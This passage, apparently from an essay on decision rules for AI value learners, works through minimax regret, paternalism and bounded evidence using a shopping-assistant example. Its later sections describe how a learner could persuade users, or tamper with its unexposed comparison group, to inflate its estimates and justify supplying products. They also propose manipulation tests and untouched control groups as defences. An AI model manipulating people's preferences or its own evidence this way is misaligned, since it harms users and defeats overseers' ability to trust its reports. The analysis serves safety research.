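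Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. About 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 86% with bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who gives preventing harm half the weight of harm caused by the state would halve the 14 to 7, compare it with 12, and release the defendant. That decision no longer seems absurd.

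Without the assumption of independence, bail could cause rearrest for anywhere from 0% to 14% of defendants. Bail could then be about 1 point better than release on the judge's score or about 6 points worse, so neither option dominates.

Koch and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they rank full descriptions of what would happen under every option. Contradictions can arise when someone ranks only what actually happens. The proof answers the objection that such preferences are incoherent, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to have them.

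### Not knowing which choices to trust

In the examples so far, the decision-maker has known what counts as good for people but not all the facts. Naik and Reck consider a planner who knows what a person would choose in every frame, but not which frame reveals her true preferences. The planner could assign each frame a weight and average the results. If no single set of weights seems right, the planner can consider every plausible set and choose the policy whose lowest average across those sets is highest. This approach lies between using a single set of weights and using maximin over all frames.

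A planner with one set of weights can still be cautious. Under what Naik and Reck call *paternalistic risk aversion*, if two policies do equally well on average, the planner prefers the one on which the frames disagree less. It would prefer a policy worth 5 in both frames to one worth 10 in one frame and 0 in the other.

They apply this to defaults such as the contribution rate of a pension plan. People often stay with a default as if switching cost them something. The cost may be real, such as time and effort, or it may reflect a bias that the planner should ignore. If the planner knows which rate a person would actively choose, making that rate the default is best under every weight, because the person gets it without switching.

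Usually the planner doesn't know. A middling default suits many people fairly well, while an extreme one makes nearly everyone choose for themselves. Suppose people act as if switching costs 10 points. With the middling default, 40% switch, and the others' unsuitable rates cost 3 points per person when averaged over everyone. With the extreme default, everyone switches and gets the right rate. If *w* is the weight on the view that the switching cost is real, the losses per person are

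3 + 4*w* for the middling default and 10*w* for the extreme one.

The extreme default is better if *w* is below 0.5. If the plausible weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, the worst case is 0.6, where the middling default loses 5.4 and the extreme one loses 6. The cautious planner therefore chooses the middling default. If the weights run from 0.1 to 0.4, the planner chooses the extreme one. Naik and Reck prove more generally that, in their model, if the middling default is best for some weight strictly inside the plausible set, it is the only cautious choice.

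Corrective taxes raise the same question. Suppose people act as if each extra unit of a product gave them $4 of benefit that may not be real. If the planner were sure that it was a bias, the right tax would be $4 a unit, and if the benefit had a 25% chance of being real, it would be $3. When the plausible chances run from 25% to 50%, the cautious tax depends on how the influence works:

- If the product gives people a pleasure that may not count, the worst case is that it doesn't, so the planner uses the 25% and charges $3.
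- If buying the product relieves a craving that may not count, the worst case is that the suffering is real, so the planner uses the 50% and charges $2.

People's purchases could be identical in the two cases. The tax differs because the planner has to decide whether the disputed feeling makes life better or worse than having no such feeling, and choices don't reveal that. This result depends heavily on assumptions about comparing welfare across frames, which Naik and Reck acknowledge may be objectionable.

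### Trials, delay and further evidence

The trial does well in the shopping example because it limits the loss from a mistake, but it can only do so if it is reversible. A month with the product may change what the woman wants. Suppose a quarter of the people who would not have wanted it get used to it, keep it and lose 20 points instead of 4. The average loss from the trial among people who would not have wanted the product is then 8 points. With *p* between 0.57 and 1, the trial's lowest value falls to 0, so a maximin learner would no longer prefer it to withholding. Minimax regret would switch to supplying, which could now fall only 2.9 points short of the best action, while the trial could still fall 4 short.

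Waiting helps if the influence wears off. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of the average effect had gone after five to ten months. Suppose 160 people would have wanted the product anyway and the campaign won over another 120. If the assistant waits six months, at least 80% of those 120 lose interest, and nobody else changes their mind, then at most 24 of the 120 still want it. Among everyone who still wants it, *p* is at least 160/184, or about 0.87, and supplying is best across the whole range. But the woman has gone without the product for six months, and waiting would not help the patient whose medicine permanently changed what she wants.

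The learner can sometimes lose less by asking a question. If *q*, the share of exposed people who would have wanted the product anyway, is 0.40 and the learner doesn't assume monotone response, *p* lies between 0.14 and 0.57, so the trial could lose up to 2.6 points or gain up to 1.7. In the earlier example, *p* was at least 0.74 for people who had bought similar products and at most 0.11 for the rest. If the learner knows those figures, it should ask the woman which group she belongs to and order the trial only if she is a past buyer. This avoids an average loss of at least 2.9 points for the 90 people out of 280 who are not past buyers. Averaged over all 280, that is about 0.9 points per person, so the question is worth asking if the burden of answering it is smaller than that.

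Imprecise new evidence can still be useful. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put a treatment's survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but it contributes nothing to this result. If a second source of evidence put *p* between 0.30 and 0.75, the learner could combine it with the range of 0.57 to 1 and conclude that the trial is best.

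With a finite sample, the learner must also allow for sampling error. Manski defines the regret of a decision rule as the chance that it chooses wrongly, over repeated samples, times the loss when it does. If *p* is 0.9, supplying is worth 7 and the trial 5, so a rule that wrongly orders the trial 30% of the time has a regret of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Conventional hypothesis tests don't account for the size of the loss. They usually cap the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5% but allow a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting a better one, and these limits aren't based on patients' welfare.

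*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes what minimax regret implies when a planner relies on an experiment with a different population. If the effects in the two populations can differ only slightly relative to the sampling error, the planner should choose the option the experiment supports. If they could differ more, the planner should randomise, leaning towards that option. If they could differ greatly, the planner should ignore the experiment. A learner that used an experiment on political persuasion to predict the effect of a product campaign might well be in the last position.

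A more capable learner doesn't get a narrower range from the same data and assumptions. Dominitz and Manski wrote in 2025 that they saw no indication that AI systems based on machine learning would outperform humans on missing data problems. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a capable system may think of better experiments or find records that a human analyst would miss, but it would still need that evidence to narrow the range.

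### Does caution lead to paralysis?

A learner that acted only when one option dominated all the others would often do nothing. With the full range for *p*, a maximin learner would withhold from every exposed person. Several of the alignment notions that Carroll and colleagues compared had the same problem.

A value learner can often make a decision without anything close to an exact figure. The trial is best for any *p* from 0.4 to 0.8, so a range 40 points wide can settle the choice. Even when no option dominates, the learner can choose by minimax regret. This rule also counts the possible loss from inaction, since withholding could forgo 10 points.

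A cautious rule can even favour supplying, the bolder action. Suppose there is no trial, and *p* is between 0.57 and 1. A learner that used the imputed *q* of 40%, together with monotone response, would set *p* at 0.57, the lowest value in the range, and withhold, because supplying would then lose 2.9 points on average. A learner that applied minimax regret to the whole range would supply, because withholding could forgo 10 points and supplying could lose only 2.9. A learner that applied maximin would still withhold, so the charge of paralysis seems fair against maximin with a wide range, but not against ranges in general.

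### Who decides what is good for her?

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. The woman wants the product, but the assistant may refuse to buy it because of what she would have wanted without the campaign. If she had never seen the campaign and wanted the product just as much, the assistant would have bought it at once.

The survey does not justify the payoff of −20 for supplying a product she would not otherwise have wanted. The designers might choose −18 instead. With *p* between 0.57 and 1, that would lower the largest regret of supplying from 4.6 to 3.7, below the trial's 4, so supplying would become the minimax-regret choice. Manski warns that economists sometimes choose a measure of welfare because it justifies policies they already favour. A company that sells the product could likewise choose an assistant's payoffs to justify supplying it.

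One reply is to give her present wants some weight of their own. Suppose the designers put a weight of *w* on the view that what she wants now is what counts, in which case supplying is worth 10 and the trial 6 whatever she would have wanted before. The learner then replaces *p* with

*w* + (1 − *w*)*p*.

With *p* at least 0.57, this is at least 0.8 whenever *w* is 0.53 or more. Designers who lean even slightly towards her present wants should therefore let her have the product, and they don't need to narrow the range for *p* any further. With the full range for *p*, *w* would have to be at least 0.8.

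How much control the learner has also matters. If she can easily buy the product elsewhere, an assistant that suggests a trial and explains why only slows her down. If the learner controls her money or medical care, the same decision overrides her. Designers could let her overrule the learner in either case, which would protect her from their mistakes but not from the campaign's influence.

### When the learner can change the evidence

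The calculations so far don't account for the learner's own effect on the evidence. A learner that talks to people, recommends products or manages their care can change what they want, which also changes the evidence about what they would have wanted without influence.

Armstrong's *heroin model* is a thought experiment about this. An AI system can force heroin on a person or leave her alone. It starts out more than 90% sure that she doesn't want heroin, so it leaves her alone. Then it learns exactly how she would behave. If forced to take heroin, she would desperately seek more, and if left alone, she would mildly avoid it.

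The system assumes that people always act rationally on fixed preferences, so only a conditional preference fits her behaviour: she strongly wants heroin if the system forces it on her and mildly wants to avoid it if not. The system scores satisfying the strong preference at 2 and the mild one at 1, so it forces heroin on her. Learning the facts has made it behave worse because it did not allow for the possibility that the drug might replace her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no further observation of her behaviour would correct this.

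A weakness in the model is that it compares 2 with 1, although the person's behaviour can't show how she ranks the two situations, because she never chooses whether the system gives her heroin. If 1,000 points were subtracted from everything that happens after a forced dose, the model would predict exactly the same actions from her. A learner that kept every reward function that fits her behaviour would find that neither of its actions dominates, and it would need evidence or assumptions about her ranking. The model's system avoids that uncertainty only by fixing the scores in advance.

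Bounds can fail in a similar way. Suppose the shopping assistant uses the two monotone assumptions, which put *q* between 0.40 and 0.70, and orders a trial for every exposed person who wants the product. It then persuades more exposed people to want it, raising the share from 70% to 90%. The range widens to 0.40 to 0.90, because the upper limit on *q* is the share who want the product now. But the persuasion can't have changed what anyone would have wanted without influence.

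Suppose the learner treats every *q* in its current range as equally plausible. Before the persuasion, it expects the trials for 280 people to be worth 1,080 points in total. Afterwards, it expects the trials for 360 people to be worth 1,160, an apparent gain of 80 points. But the 80 extra people would not have wanted the product without influence, so each of their trials loses 4 points and the true total has fallen by 320.

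Maximin gives the learner no reason to do this, since the lowest possible total falls from 480 to 160. But the learner could also influence the comparison group. If it persuaded unexposed people until 80% of them wanted the product and still counted them as unexposed, its lower limit on *q* would rise to 0.80. Its lower limit on *p* would then be 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, and supplying would appear best across the whole range. The true *p* could still be as low as 0.44, and supplying would then lose 6.7 points per person.

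*Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes a possible test for whether a learner is manipulating people. Rescaling the possible preferences makes no difference to a learner that can't change people, but it can change which preferences are easiest for a manipulative learner to satisfy. If people's final values depend heavily on such details of the learner's initial goal, the learner is probably manipulating them. The test fails if the learner makes people agree with whatever it suggests, because learners with many different goals would do that.

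The same post suggests defining people's preferences counterfactually, but notes that it isn't fully clear how. One way to do this is to use only evidence from before the learner acted. The range for *q* then stays at 0.40 to 0.70 whatever the learner does later. After the persuasion, between 160 and 280 of the 360 people who want the product would have wanted it anyway, so *p* is between 0.44 and 0.78. The learner would still order trials, but it would expect 760 points in total, down from 1,080. It would therefore have no reason to persuade anyone.

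But old evidence goes out of date. If *q* could have drifted by 5 points in either direction, *p* would lie between 0.39 and 0.83, and the trial would no longer be best across that whole range. A learner that used only old evidence also couldn't learn from a customer who complains about what it bought her. Its designers could let new evidence make it more cautious but never less, but a learner that found withholding easier could then provoke complaints.

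A better source of fresh evidence is a random group of exposed people whom the learner leaves alone. If 70% of them still want the product, the upper limit stays at 0.70, and if that share changes, the limit changes too. The learner must not influence the group, even through friends it has persuaded, and someone else should choose the members and keep the records. A platform that has shaped every user's recommendations since they signed up has no such group, and if it started one today, the members would already have been influenced.
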